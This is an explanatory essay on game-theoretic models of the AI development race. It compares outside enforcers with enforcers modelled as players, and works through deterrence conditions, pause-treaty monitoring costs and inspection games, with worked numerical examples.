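# Endogenous and Exogenous Enforcers in Cooperation Games Among Competing Developers

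## What is an enforcer in a cooperation game, and when is it a player?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In a cooperation game, everyone would do better if all held back, but each gains by not holding back. Arms races are often cooperation games, and the race among companies and states to build more capable artificial intelligence may be one too. An enforcer is a third party that changes the players' incentives by punishing those who don't hold back.

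Economists and political scientists model enforcers in two ways. An exogenous enforcer is part of the rules of the game. The modeller fixes the probability that it catches an offender and the size of the penalty, and the players cannot change either. An endogenous enforcer is a player with its own incentives, so the modeller has to work out whether it will enforce the rules. The choice can reverse a model's conclusion, because a ban that always holds under an exogenous enforcer may collapse when the enforcer needs an incentive to punish violations.

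### The two-developer game

Two developers, which can be firms or states, build a risky technology and compete over it. Each chooses between "safe" (careful and slower) and "rush" without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below include everything a developer cares about, such as profit and the risk of disaster. The first number in each cell is developer 1's payoff.

| | Developer 2: safe | Developer 2: rush |
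|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1: safe** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **Developer 1: rush** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

If developer 2 is safe, developer 1 gets 4 by being safe and 6 by rushing. If developer 2 rushes, developer 1 gets 0 by being safe and 2 by rushing. Developer 1 therefore gains 2 by rushing, whatever developer 2 does, and the same reasoning holds for developer 2. Both rush and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both were safe. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

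An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. In *Award ceremony speech*, given for the 1994 economics prize to John Nash, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, Mäler added that the players must also have correct expectations of one another. In the two-developer game, only "both rush" is an equilibrium, because either developer can raise its payoff to 6 by rushing when both are careful, and a careful developer facing a rusher can raise its payoff from 0 to 2 by rushing too. An equilibrium is stable, but it can be bad for every player.

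The numbers are invented, and real races need not have this structure. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out when they would. In their model, two countries race towards an AI that could replace human thinking in most economically and militarily important tasks. The winner gets a prize A and the loser a smaller prize B. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk of catastrophe. A careful country beats an accelerating one with some probability x below one half, so accelerating against a careful rival adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to a country's expected prize. If that exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, mutual care and mutual racing are both equilibria, and the difficulty is getting each country to expect the other to be careful.

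If A is 21, B is 1 and x is 0.2, accelerating is worth 6. The dilemma remains with a shared cost of 4 but disappears with a shared cost of 8. The calculation assumes that both countries make the same estimate of the danger, an assumption Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation. In the two-developer game, which is the harder case, the payoffs already include the fear of disaster, and rushing still has the higher payoff.

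The bad outcome can also arise without shrewd players. Evolutionary game theory studies populations whose members copy whichever strategy earns more instead of calculating the best reply. Suppose a share s of a large population of developers is safe, the rest rush, and developers meet in random pairs. A safe developer then earns 4s on average, and a rusher earns 6s + 2(1 − s), which is 4s + 2. The rusher earns 2 more for any value of s, so imitation alone drives out the safe developers. Random shocks can weaken this effect. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) uses a model with such shocks to study whether AI developers will follow ethical principles. In that model, cooperation does best in small groups with a low cost of cooperating and a high perceived risk of failure.

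### Getting by without a third party

Repeated play is one way to sustain cooperation, because each developer can base its choice in one round on what the other did in the last. Suppose each stays safe until the other rushes once, and then rushes forever. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a developer values the next round relative to the present one. Staying safe is worth 4 in every round, or 4/(1 − δ) in total. Rushing brings 6 at once and 2 in every later round, or 6 + 2δ/(1 − δ) in total. Staying safe is therefore worth at least as much as rushing whenever δ is at least one half.

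That arrangement has two weak points. Abraham and colleagues recall that cooperation unravels if the players know which round is the last, because nobody has a reason to be careful in that round, so nobody has one in the round before it, and so on back to the start. A race for a decisive technology has no fixed last round, but it ends when somebody wins. As a win gets closer, the prospect of future rounds gives developers less reason to be careful now.

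The other weak point is information, because a developer can only respond to a betrayal that it sees. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) proved that in the extreme case, where no two traders ever meet twice and nobody can learn how a new partner behaved in earlier deals, every trader cheats at every opportunity. Two AI developers do meet again, but each works in private, so one may skip safety tests without the other being able to tell.

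The developers might instead promise to be careful. The value of that promise depends on commitment, a player's ability to bind itself in advance to an action it may later want to drop. A player without commitment can still make threats and promises, but others will discount any that would go against its interest when the time came to carry them out. Mäler credited Selten with the method for eliminating equilibria that rest on such empty threats. In the two-developer game, a promise to be safe is empty without commitment, because breaking it always raises a developer's payoff by 2.

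Penalties can make a promise credible, but somebody has to impose them. The race model in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) lets developers agree beforehand to be safe, and only those who agree and then break their word can be punished. The punisher is either the betrayed partner or a third party outside the race. A partner that punishes slows its own progress, which is a serious disadvantage in a race.

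### Observing, reporting, punishing

A third party can observe what developers do, report what it finds, and punish those who rushed. A traffic officer who clocks a speeding car, writes the ticket and collects the fine does all three. A monitor is the third party that observes developers and reports on them. An enforcer is whoever imposes the penalty, and may or may not be the monitor.

Milgrom and colleagues split enforcement among several parties in their model of medieval trade, which they based on the merchant courts of the Champagne fairs. Before a deal, a trader pays a small fee to ask a judge whether the prospective partner has any unpaid judgments. If the trader asked beforehand and is then cheated, he may bring a case, again at a cost, and the judge awards damages. No state enforces the award, so the cheat can refuse to pay. But the judge records the debt, and later partners who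 ask about the cheat will refuse to deal honestly with him. The victim therefore reports the offence, the judge establishes it and tells those who ask, and only the other merchants punish the cheat.

The scheme can sustain honest trade even when cheating is very profitable. In one of their examples, cheating pays seven times as much as an honest deal, the query uses up a third of the honest profit, and half of any assets transferred in settlement are lost. Honest trade is still an equilibrium if the discount factor is at least 0.9. The model is weaker as history. Edwards and Ogilvie found in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* that public authorities, not private arrangements among merchants, enforced contracts at the fairs, but the logic of the split does not depend on that dispute.

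A punisher can even deter an offence without seeing it. In Shichijo's (2019) *Third person enforcement in a prisoner's dilemma game*, two people play a prisoner's dilemma with each other once, and each then plays further rounds of the same game with a third person. The third person never learns what happened in the first encounter, but the prospect of being punished by that person later can still make the two cooperate in it.

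Distinguishing these jobs helps because each can fail on its own. A monitor may not inspect if inspecting is expensive. The standard model of this failure is the inspection game, in which one side chooses whether to comply and the other chooses whether to inspect at a cost. A monitor may also inspect but stay quiet in return for a benefit from the developer, which is called collusion. Finally, an enforcer may receive a truthful report and not act on it because punishing is costly or unpopular. More money for inspections would not fix the second or third failure.

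### Input or result

An enforcer is exogenous if its behaviour is an input to the model, and endogenous if its behaviour is a result of the model. For an exogenous enforcer, the modeller fixes a detection probability p (the chance that a developer who rushes is caught) and a penalty F (what that developer then loses), so the enforcer has perfect commitment by assumption. For an endogenous enforcer, p and F result from the choices of a player that weighs what it loses by inspecting and punishing against what it gains. Its threats, like the developers' promises, must therefore be credible. If the enforcer would lose something by imposing the penalty and gain nothing, the threat is empty, and developers who can work this out will rush.

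Greif and Kingston (2011), in *Institutions*, found the same divide across the whole economic study of laws, norms and organisations. Some scholars treat institutions as the rules of the game and enforcement as a separate matter with its own cost. Others treat institutions as equilibria, in which people follow a rule because of what they expect from everyone else, including police and judges. For example, Americans drive on the right chiefly because they expect oncoming cars to do the same. A law telling women to drive on the right and men on the left would be clear, but nobody would have a reason to obey it. Greif and Kingston regard the two approaches as complements, but hold that the equilibrium must ultimately also explain the behaviour of those who enforce the rules.

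Econlib's *John F. Nash* explains that players in a cooperative game can make enforceable agreements, whereas in a non-cooperative game any cooperation has to enforce itself. Cooperative game theory, despite its name, is therefore not the study of how cooperation comes about. If the two-developer game is cooperative, the developers sign a contract to be safe, their joint payoff rises from 4 to 8, and at most they argue over how to divide it. Something must enforce that contract, but in this game it has no budget and cannot fail. It is the extreme case of an exogenous enforcer, equivalent to certain detection and a penalty that is always large enough to deter a breach.

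In models at the other end, the enforcer makes its own choices. In the game behind *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), developers choose whether to comply with the rules, users choose whether to trust the product, and regulators choose whether to enforce. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky model an enforcer whose own payoff falls as it inflicts more harm on an offender. Without a further incentive, it would punish nobody. In equilibrium it punishes because it benefits from other people's cooperation, and everyone else would stop cooperating if it let an offence go unpunished.

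Many models are mixed, so it helps to apply the test to each job separately. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, analysed a pact between two states to pause frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Each state gains from a joint pause, but each can advance in secret. A state that discovers a secret advance punishes the other by restarting its own programme, and Gan checks that restarting is then worth the extra cost and risk. Punishment is therefore a result of the model, not an assumption. The states buy monitoring, but the model contains no inspector who might be lazy or take bribes.

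How long the pact can hold depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. In Gan's illustrative scenario, it can hold through month 18.9 of the pause. If monitoring cost half as much, it could hold through month 31.8, and if monitoring cost twice as much, it could not hold even at the start. The calculation does not cover whether inspectors hired at any of these prices would report truthfully.

The distinction began to matter in practice on 12 September 2026, when the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours, as *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported. Anthropic's chief executive opened the exchange with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed that each company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to verify its safety practices and report incidents. He called this the key step for making any promise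 to slow down verifiable. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind favours a standards body that would test models before release, while Elon Musk would have rivals review one another's. All of these plans need someone to check compliance. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Amodei's evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. A modeller who gives them a fixed chance of catching a breach assumes that they will look hard and will speak up about the company that hosts them.

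## What does a model with an outside enforcer show?

If the enforcer is exogenous, a modeller can work out how likely detection must be, and how heavy the penalty, for developers to do better by taking care than by rushing.

### The deterrence condition

Add an enforcer to the two-developer game. It catches a developer who rushes with probability p and takes F from it, and it never punishes a careful one. Rushing now costs p × F on average. Without the enforcer, rushing paid 2 more than being safe whatever the rival did, so safe is the better choice when p × F is at least 2. In any other game, replace the 2 with whatever a developer gains by rushing. (At exact equality the two choices tie, and the usual assumption is that the developer is then careful.)

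With F = 8, p must be at least 2/8 = 0.25. The table gives a rusher's average payoff for p just below and just above this threshold. For comparison, a safe developer earns 4 against a safe rival and 0 against a rusher.

| Enforcer | Expected penalty | Rush against a safe rival | Rush against a rusher | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 | 2 | Both rush |
| p = 0.2, F = 8 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 0.4 | Both rush |
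| p = 0.25, F = 8 | 2 | 4 | 0 | Tie; both safe by assumption |
| p = 0.2, F = 16 | 3.2 | 2.8 | −1.2 | Both safe |

At p = 0.2, a penalty of 8 fails to deter rushing, but doubling it to 16 restores care without more inspections. With the penalty of 8, both developers still rush and each gets 0.4 on average, less than the 2 they would each get with no enforcer. With the penalty of 16, nobody rushes, so the enforcer never collects a penalty and each developer earns 4.

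Developers might therefore ask for an enforcer, even a harsh one. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, a summary of work with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, argues that in AI races resembling a prisoner's dilemma, a developer may prefer a more severe penalty if that is what keeps its competitors from defecting. According to the same work, money for safety research alone does less than a subsidy paid only to developers who pass a safety audit, or a penalty for those who fail one. In the two-developer game, a reward of 2 for certified care would have the same effect as an expected penalty of 2, but the third party would have to pay the reward to both developers every time, while a penalty that works costs it only the inspections.

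Penalties are limited, though, because a developer can only lose what it has. If an enforcer can take at most 1.5 from a small company, rushing still has a payoff 0.5 higher than not rushing, even when detection is certain.

### Cheap deterrence and its limits

The modern version of this calculation dates from 1968, when the economist Gary Becker published the essay later reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). Jeremy Bentham had already held that a punishment must outweigh what the offender gains. Becker developed this idea into a general theory, assuming that a person commits an offence when its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. The theory explains offences by differences in benefits and costs, without assuming a special criminal motive. Becker's definition of crime included tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery,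 so the theory easily covers a developer who skips a required safety test.

Becker's main question was how much enforcement a society should pay for. He added up the net harm from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of the punishments. A fine costs society almost nothing, because somebody else receives the money, whereas a prison sentence costs society more than the prisoner loses, because others pay for the guards and the food. The best policy minimises this total, and it may leave some offences undeterred because stopping them would cost more than the harm they cause.

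His best-known result is that if offenders care only about the probability of punishment, p, multiplied by its size, society can cut p, raise the punishment in proportion, and get the same deterrence with fewer police. In the two-developer game, a penalty of 8 with p = 0.25, a penalty of 80 with p = 0.025 and a penalty of 800 with p = 0.0025 all give an expected penalty of 2. In the limit, the cheapest enforcer almost never checks and imposes a ruinous penalty on anyone it catches.

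Becker gave reasons to stop short of that limit, one of which is the offender's attitude to risk. People who like risk respond more to a rise in the chance of punishment than to an equal percentage rise in its severity, and Becker cited studies of seven American felonies in which the chance usually had the larger effect. Rare but severe penalties would deter such people less than the expected penalty p × F suggests. Nobody has measured AI developers' attitudes to risk, but a company that stakes its existence on winning a race seems more likely to seek risk than to avoid it.

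Another reason is that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high. Becker noted that English courts of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries seldom carried out the death penalties that the law prescribed for lesser crimes. Suppose that doubling F from 8 to 16 makes the enforcer in the two-developer game half as likely to act, so that p falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The expected penalty is still 1.6, and both developers rush. The calculation in the last row of the table holds only if p stays fixed.

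In Becker's theory, enforcement costs money, and spending more on police and courts raises p, the probability of punishment. But a single planner who wants the best for society chooses how much to spend, and the basic theory assumes that enforcers neither take bribes nor shirk.

### When the prize dwarfs the penalty

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, put an outside enforcer into a race for AI supremacy. Two developers compete over W rounds. In each round they share a revenue b in proportion to their speed, and whoever finishes the last round first wins a prize B. A careful developer pays a safety cost c in every round and moves at speed 1. A rusher skips that cost and moves at a higher speed s, but risks a disaster that would destroy everything it has earned. In each round there is also a fixed probability that somebody exposes the rusher, which then earns nothing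 for that round. Han and colleagues call this "a simple form of regulation".

Their standard numbers are b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. Without the prize and the disaster, two careful developers each get half the revenue minus the safety cost, or b/2 − c = 1. A rusher facing a careful rival gets 1.5/2.5 of the revenue, which is 2.4. It gains 1.4 by rushing and loses 2.4 if exposed, so the deterrence condition requires a detection probability of 1.4/2.4, or about 0.58.

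The prize changes this in Han and colleagues' short race, where W is 100 and B is 10,000. Two careful developers split the prize, which is worth 50 per round to each. A rusher with a careful rival takes the whole prize and finishes in two thirds of the time, which is worth 150 per round. The gain from rushing is now about 100 per round, and the enforcer can take away only 2.4, so even certain exposure would not deter it. Han and colleagues also tried taking away the exposed developer's revenue in later rounds as well, but that did not help either.

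In short races, the outcome depends on speed and the risk of disaster, but not on the probability of detection. Two rushers share the same prize as two careful developers but get it s times sooner, if they survive. A pair of developers therefore does better by being careful if the disaster risk exceeds 1 − 1/s, which is 0.33 at the standard speed of s = 1.5. In a population with equal numbers of both types, care spreads by imitation only if the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78. This threshold is higher because a rusher wins the whole prize against careful rivals and half of it against other rushers, while a careful developer wins half against its own kind and nothing against rushers. The rusher's average winnings are therefore three times as large, and they arrive s times sooner.

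When the risk of disaster is between 0.33 and 0.78, the developers would all be better off being careful, yet they drift into rushing. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and, for short races, recommend regulation only there. Above it, fear of disaster is enough to keep developers careful. Below it, Han and colleagues hold that safety rules would lower welfare, but they measure welfare as the average payoff of the developers. When they let a disaster spread, it reaches only rival developers. Including users and bystanders, whom the model leaves out, would shrink the region where rushing is best for all.

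The dilemma zone also grows with the number of developers. The upper threshold rises from 0.78 with two developers to 0.94 with five, because a single rusher can beat all the careful developers to the prize.

Detection matters in long races. If W is a million, the same prize is worth only a hundredth of a point per round, so nearly all of a developer's payoff is revenue that the enforcer can take away. Without detection, always being careful outcompetes always rushing only when the disaster risk exceeds about 0.64, but with a detection probability of 0.5, it does so at any disaster risk. An enforcer can even be too strong in a long race, by Han and colleagues' measure. If the disaster risk is 0.3 and nobody monitors, two rushers average 1.4 per round and two careful developers average 1, so forcing both rushers to be careful lowers each one's average by 0.4.

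The people running the AI race disagree about whether it is short or long in this sense. It is clearer that the penalty F in the deterrence condition has to grow with the prize. Suspending sales of an unsafe product might restrain a developer who depends on those sales, but it will not restrain one who expects to win everything within a few years.

Two later studies remove the enforcer but keep the risk of disaster. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models play an idealised AI race with per-round payoffs of 1.0, 0.6, 2.4 and 2.0, the values that Han and colleagues' formulas give when the detection probability is zero. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) works out the equilibria for developers who either always rush or never do. Against a careful rival, a rusher who escapes disaster earns 121.6 over the whole race, and a careful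 developer earns 59. Against a rusher, they earn 68 and 5.4 respectively. The gain from rushing is 62.6 in both cases.

The gain from rushing is the same against either kind of rival, but a rusher has more to lose against a careful one. A disaster wipes out all of a rusher's winnings, which are 121.6 against a careful rival and 68 against another rusher. Dividing the gain by the loss gives the disaster risk that would deter rushing, which is 0.515 against a careful rival and 0.921 against a rusher. At any risk in between, two careful developers stay careful and two rushers keep rushing. The disaster acts like an outside enforcer that confiscates all winnings, so a regulator with the same power could be strong enough to keep careful developers careful but too weak to make two rushers careful again.

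### Customers as a second line of defence

So far only the enforcer has reacted to unsafe work. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, added users who can check a product and stop using it. They treat regulation as "part of the rules of the game" and do not model regulators as players.

A user and a developer meet for r rounds. Adopting a safe product gives the user a benefit, which Bashir and colleagues set at 4. Adopting an unsafe product gives the user only a fraction μ of that benefit, and μ can be negative, in which case the product does harm. The developer also earns 4 when the user adopts. Making the product safe costs the developer c, and the developer receives a punishment v if the user adopts an unsafe product. Since the punishment follows every adoption of an unsafe product, v is best read as the expected penalty, p × F.

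When users always adopt and never check, a safe developer earns 4 − c and an unsafe one earns 4 − v. Safe is the better choice when v exceeds c, which is the deterrence condition again. Other users check every round, at a cost, and quit after one bad experience, so an unsafe developer sells to them once in ten rounds and averages (4 − v)/10. With c = 0.5 and a weak punishment of v = 0.1, a safe developer earns 3.5, while an unsafe one earns 3.9 with trusting users and 0.39 with vigilant ones, so the loss of customers deters far more than the punishment does.

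Bashir and colleagues also included users who trust conditionally. After three safe rounds in a row, these users check only a quarter of the time, and they return to constant checking if they catch the developer being unsafe. Over ten rounds with a safe developer, this cuts the expected number of checks by a little more than half.

They then let both populations imitate whatever pays. Three simple outcomes can be stable, meaning that the populations return to them after a small disturbance:

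- Nobody adopts and developers are unsafe. This is stable whenever unsafe products harm their users (μ below zero).
- Everybody adopts and developers are unsafe. This is stable when unsafe products are still worth having (μ above zero) and the punishment is smaller than the cost of safety.
- Everybody adopts and developers are safe. This is stable when the punishment exceeds the cost of safety.

The good outcome thus requires v above c, but this condition does not guarantee it. If unsafe products are harmful, the outcome with no users is stable however large the punishment is, because the penalty falls only on products that somebody adopts. A developer without customers saves c by being careless and pays no fine. A market that has collapsed through distrust can therefore stay collapsed even under a strict regulator.

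Users' checking influences which outcome the populations reach. In simulations with a punishment of 0.1 and a safety cost of 0.5, the punishment was too small to deter anyone by itself, but developers still became safe when the cost of checking was low. At a cost of 0.5 per check, safety rose and fell in cycles as users checked less and developers took advantage. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers became unsafe, and users left. When Bashir and colleagues replaced imitation with trial-and-error learning, safe development persisted at higher checking costs because some learners kept trying the vigilant strategies.

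These results support cheap audits and public documentation as a partial substitute for strong penalties. They apply to harms that customers can notice and avoid by leaving, which excludes a catastrophe that strikes users and non-users alike. Bashir and colleagues list the missing regulator as a limitation, since their model represents it only as the number v.

### Paying for detection

In all these models detection comes free to the developers. Gan, whose pact between two states appeared earlier, makes the states buy it, so the deterrence condition has to share the stage with a budget. The game has a leader and a follower in AI capability, and each can pause or secretly advance. Both have the same payoffs:

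| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Gan calculates the payoffs from simpler quantities. Surviving is worth 1 to each state. Strategic control is worth another 4, which the two states split equally unless one advances alone and takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each state therefore gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5. The other payoffs are calculated the same way, and together they form a prisoner's dilemma.

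The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it accepts, each state pays 27m up front, and then both choose whether to pause or advance. If only one advances, evidence of this turns up at an average rate of m findings per month. The paused state can respond if the evidence arrives within a certain window. When the follower is the one advancing, that window is the time it needs to catch up with the leader. The paused state then restarts its own programme, and both states get the racing payoff of 1.0.

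Cheating raises a state's payoff by 0.7 (from 2.5 to 3.2) if nobody notices, and discovery lowers it by 2.2 (from 3.2 to 1.0). The deterrence condition therefore requires a detection probability of at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. Gan converts this into a monitoring level m, the rate at which findings arrive at random. The probability of at least one finding in w months is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32 percent when m × w is about 0.383. At the start of the pause the follower needs 12 months to catch up, so the lower bound on m is 0.383/12, or 0.032 findings per month.

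Each state gets 2.5 from restraint and 1.0 from racing, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. Monitoring costs 27 per unit of m, so the upper bound on m is 0.056.

The required level of m starts well below the affordable level. But each state's stock of computing hardware keeps growing while its AI research stands still, so a follower that cheats later in the pause catches up faster. Its catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. The detection probability needed to deter it stays at 32 percent, but inspectors have less time to reach it and must look harder. At month 18 the required m is 0.054, and each state keeps 1.04 after paying for it, slightly more than the 1.0 it would get from racing. The required level reaches the affordable level at month 18.9, when the catch-up time is 6.9 months. By month 24 inspectors could still deter cheating, but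 the pact would leave each state with 0.70, so both would rather race.

A slower response shortens the pact. The last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8 if restarting takes one month, and to month 10.9 if it takes two. If both states agree to do the same safety research, restraint becomes more valuable and the date moves to month 25.5. A follower with as much computing power as the leader and only six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months, so no pact could begin at the baseline cost.

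The 32 percent figure may be too low for a safety standard, because it is only enough to make a calculating state indifferent between cheating and complying, and a state that cheats anyway succeeds 68 percent of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take about 0.19 findings per month and lower each state's payoff by 5.2, more than three times what the pact is worth to it. Each state can therefore gain from a pact with enough enforcement to deter a calculating state, but not from one with enough to protect against a state that misjudges its own interests.

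Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium no matter how good the monitoring is, since a state that expects its rival to advance does better by advancing too. The victim's threat to restart is credible at the baseline payoffs, where restarting is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6. But if a race carried an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, as in the takeoff scenario Gan uses elsewhere in the paper, the leader would rather let the follower win than race, so no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. The threat becomes credible in that case only after 6.1 months of safety research during the pause.

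Gan presents the numbers as illustrative. The values of survival and control are not based on evidence, and the cost of 27 is also an assumption, so month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a real treaty would last. The finding that the treaty eventually fails is more robust than the date, because it requires only that catch-up times shrink while budgets and stakes stay constant.

Gan also assumes that findings are truthful and public, and notes that false findings or private monitoring could make agreement harder.

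### Good enough for whom?

Treating the enforcer as fixed lets a designer calculate what it must achieve. An inspectorate for the two-developer game must catch a rusher at least one time in four if the penalty is 8, and Gan's must do so about one time in three. An enforcer that falls short of the required rate will fail even if its staff are honest and hard-working, so the calculation is useful even to a modeller who plans to treat the enforcer as a player later.

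A model with an outside enforcer specifies how often rushers are caught but gives no reason for anyone to catch them that often. Suppose an inspector catches rushers one time in four, and both developers are careful as a result. The inspector then finds no rushing and collects no penalties. If inspections take any money or effort, the inspector would do better to skip the next one, and a developer who works this out no longer faces a 0.25 probability, p, of being caught.

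## What changes when the monitor decides whether to inspect?

To work out how often a monitor would choose to inspect, we need to give it payoffs of its own in the two-developer game. An inspection lowers its payoff by 1 and always reveals whether the developer is rushing. If the monitor doesn't inspect a developer that is rushing, it loses 5, which could represent the harm to the public or the scandal when the shortcut comes to light. A developer caught rushing still loses 8, and the monitor doesn't keep the money.

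Rushing adds 2 to a developer's payoff whatever the rival does, so the monitor can treat each developer separately. The table lists the monitor's payoff first, then the developer's gain or loss compared with being safe.

| | Developer: safe | Developer: rush |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor: inspect** | −1, 0 | −1, −6 |
| **Monitor: don't inspect** | 0, 0 | −5, 2 |

None of the four cells is an equilibrium, because in each one either the monitor or the developer would rather switch. If the developer is safe, the monitor saves 1 by not inspecting. If the monitor doesn't inspect, the developer gains 2 by rushing. If the developer rushes, the monitor would rather inspect, since losing 1 is better than losing 5. A developer who expects an inspection would rather be safe.

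### The mixed equilibrium

The game has a mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other player indifferent between its options.

If the monitor inspects with probability p, a developer that rushes gains 2 and loses 8p on average, so it is indifferent about rushing when p is 2/8, or 0.25. If the developer rushes with probability r, the monitor loses 5r on average by not inspecting and 1 by inspecting, so it is indifferent about inspecting when r is 1/5. At any other pair of probabilities, at least one player would want to change its behavior.

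Each developer therefore rushes one time in five, and both are safe in 64 percent of cases. A developer's average payoff is 3.2, better than the 2 it would get with no monitor but worse than the 4 it would get if everyone were safe. The monitor loses 1 per developer on average, whether it inspects or not.

The probabilities can also describe how common each choice is in a population, even though laboratories don't decide on their safety tests at random. If developers differ slightly in what they gain by rushing, and monitors differ slightly in what an inspection costs them, each can make a definite choice while about a fifth of developers rush and about a quarter of possible inspections take place.

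### Doubling the penalty

In the model with a fixed enforcer, doubling the penalty from 8 to 16 turned two rushing developers into two careful ones. When the monitor chooses whether to inspect, the same doubling leaves the rushing rate r at 0.2, because r depends only on the monitor's own costs. The inspection rate p falls from 0.25 to 0.125, because a developer facing a penalty of 16 is indifferent between rushing and being careful when p is 2/16. The share of developers who rush without being inspected rises from 15 to 17.5 percent.

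Raising the monitor's loss from a missed violation reduces rushing, which the heavier penalty was supposed to do. If that loss is 10 instead of 5, the rushing rate falls to 1/10 and the inspection rate stays at 0.25.

| Change to the game | Monitor inspects | Developer rushes | Developer's average payoff | Monitor's average loss per developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 1 |
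| Penalty 16 instead of 8 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 1 |
| Missed violation costs 10 instead of 5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 1 |
| Inspection costs 0.5 instead of 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.5 |

In general, if rushing gains a developer g, the penalty is F, an inspection costs k and a missed violation costs L, then the monitor inspects with probability g/F and the developer rushes with probability k/L. Each side's behaviour therefore depends on the other side's payoffs. A larger gain from rushing, like a smaller penalty, makes the monitor inspect more often but doesn't change how often developers rush. If rushing gained 4 instead of 2, the monitor would inspect half the time and developers would still rush one time in five.

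The formulas hold only if F is larger than g and L is larger than k. A developer that can lose at most 1.5 rushes even when it expects an inspection every time, so raising the penalty from 1.5 to 8 cuts the probability of rushing from 100% to 20%. Raising it from 8 to 800 has no further effect. If the monitor loses less from a missed violation than from an inspection, it never inspects and both developers rush, however large the stated penalty.

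### From test bans to speeding tickets

Inspection games come from arms control. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) dates the first serious attempts to analyze them to the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned game-theoretic studies. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) considers an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as goods from an assembly line under a limit on military production, or seismic events under a nuclear test ban.

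The smallest game with a limited number of inspections has two periods and one inspection, and the other side can see when the inspector uses it. The violator gains 1 from a successful violation and loses 1 from a detected one. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, calculated that the inspector should inspect in the first period with probability 1/3. A violator who acts at once then succeeds two times in three, for an average gain of 1/3. One who waits can violate safely only if the inspector has already used its inspection, which also gives an average gain of 1/3. The inspector should save the inspection more often than not because it can't deter a later violation once the inspection is used.

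Researchers later applied such games to tax audits, fare evasion and pollution, and the survey *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) treats them as a field of their own. The argument about penalties became famous through *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* by the political scientist Tsebelis (1989), which compares a driver deciding whether to speed with a person deciding whether to go out without an umbrella. The chance of meeting a police patrol depends on how many people speed, because the police would rather relax when nobody breaks the law, whereas the chance of rain doesn't depend on how many people go out. Tsebelis called it the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" to treat the police like the weather, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint.

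Tsebelis proved that a heavier fine in the speeding game leaves the frequency of speeding unchanged and lowers the frequency of enforcement, as in the running example. Rewards for good behaviour don't reduce violations either. If a subsidy made careful development worth 1 more to a developer, the gain from rushing would fall to 1, the monitor would inspect half as often, and the rushing rate would still be 0.2. Tsebelis concluded that anyone who wants fewer violations should change the monitoring agency's payoffs, and extended the argument to regulated industries, economic sanctions and the supervision of employees. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990) later made the same claim.

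Tsebelis had thin empirical support. He cited a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences that found the evidence too weak to confirm that punishment deters crime. The evidence could be weak because penalties have no effect, or because their effect is hard to measure.

### Where the paradox breaks down

The result assumes that the penalty matters only to the offender. On the Munich transport network, which Avenhaus analysed, the inspectors' employer collects the fines. If checking a passenger costs e and the fine is b, the equilibrium share of fare dodgers is e/b, so doubling the fine halves fare dodging. A higher fine makes each inspection more profitable, and passengers have to become more honest before the network loses interest in checking them. (The model also implies that fines should exactly cover the cost of inspections. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered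 only about half. Avenhaus suspected that habitual dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors.)

*Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) makes a related objection, that Tsebelis's result is misleading for tax evasion, where the two sides' payoffs are not independent. *Does Punishment Matter?* rebuilt the game using findings from mostly British studies of criminal justice. In that version, severity can affect offending, but rewarding law-abiding people reduces it more reliably. In *Penalty and Crime* (1993), Tsebelis had already found that the result held in two richer models, one in which each side is unsure of the other's payoffs and one with more than two strategies.

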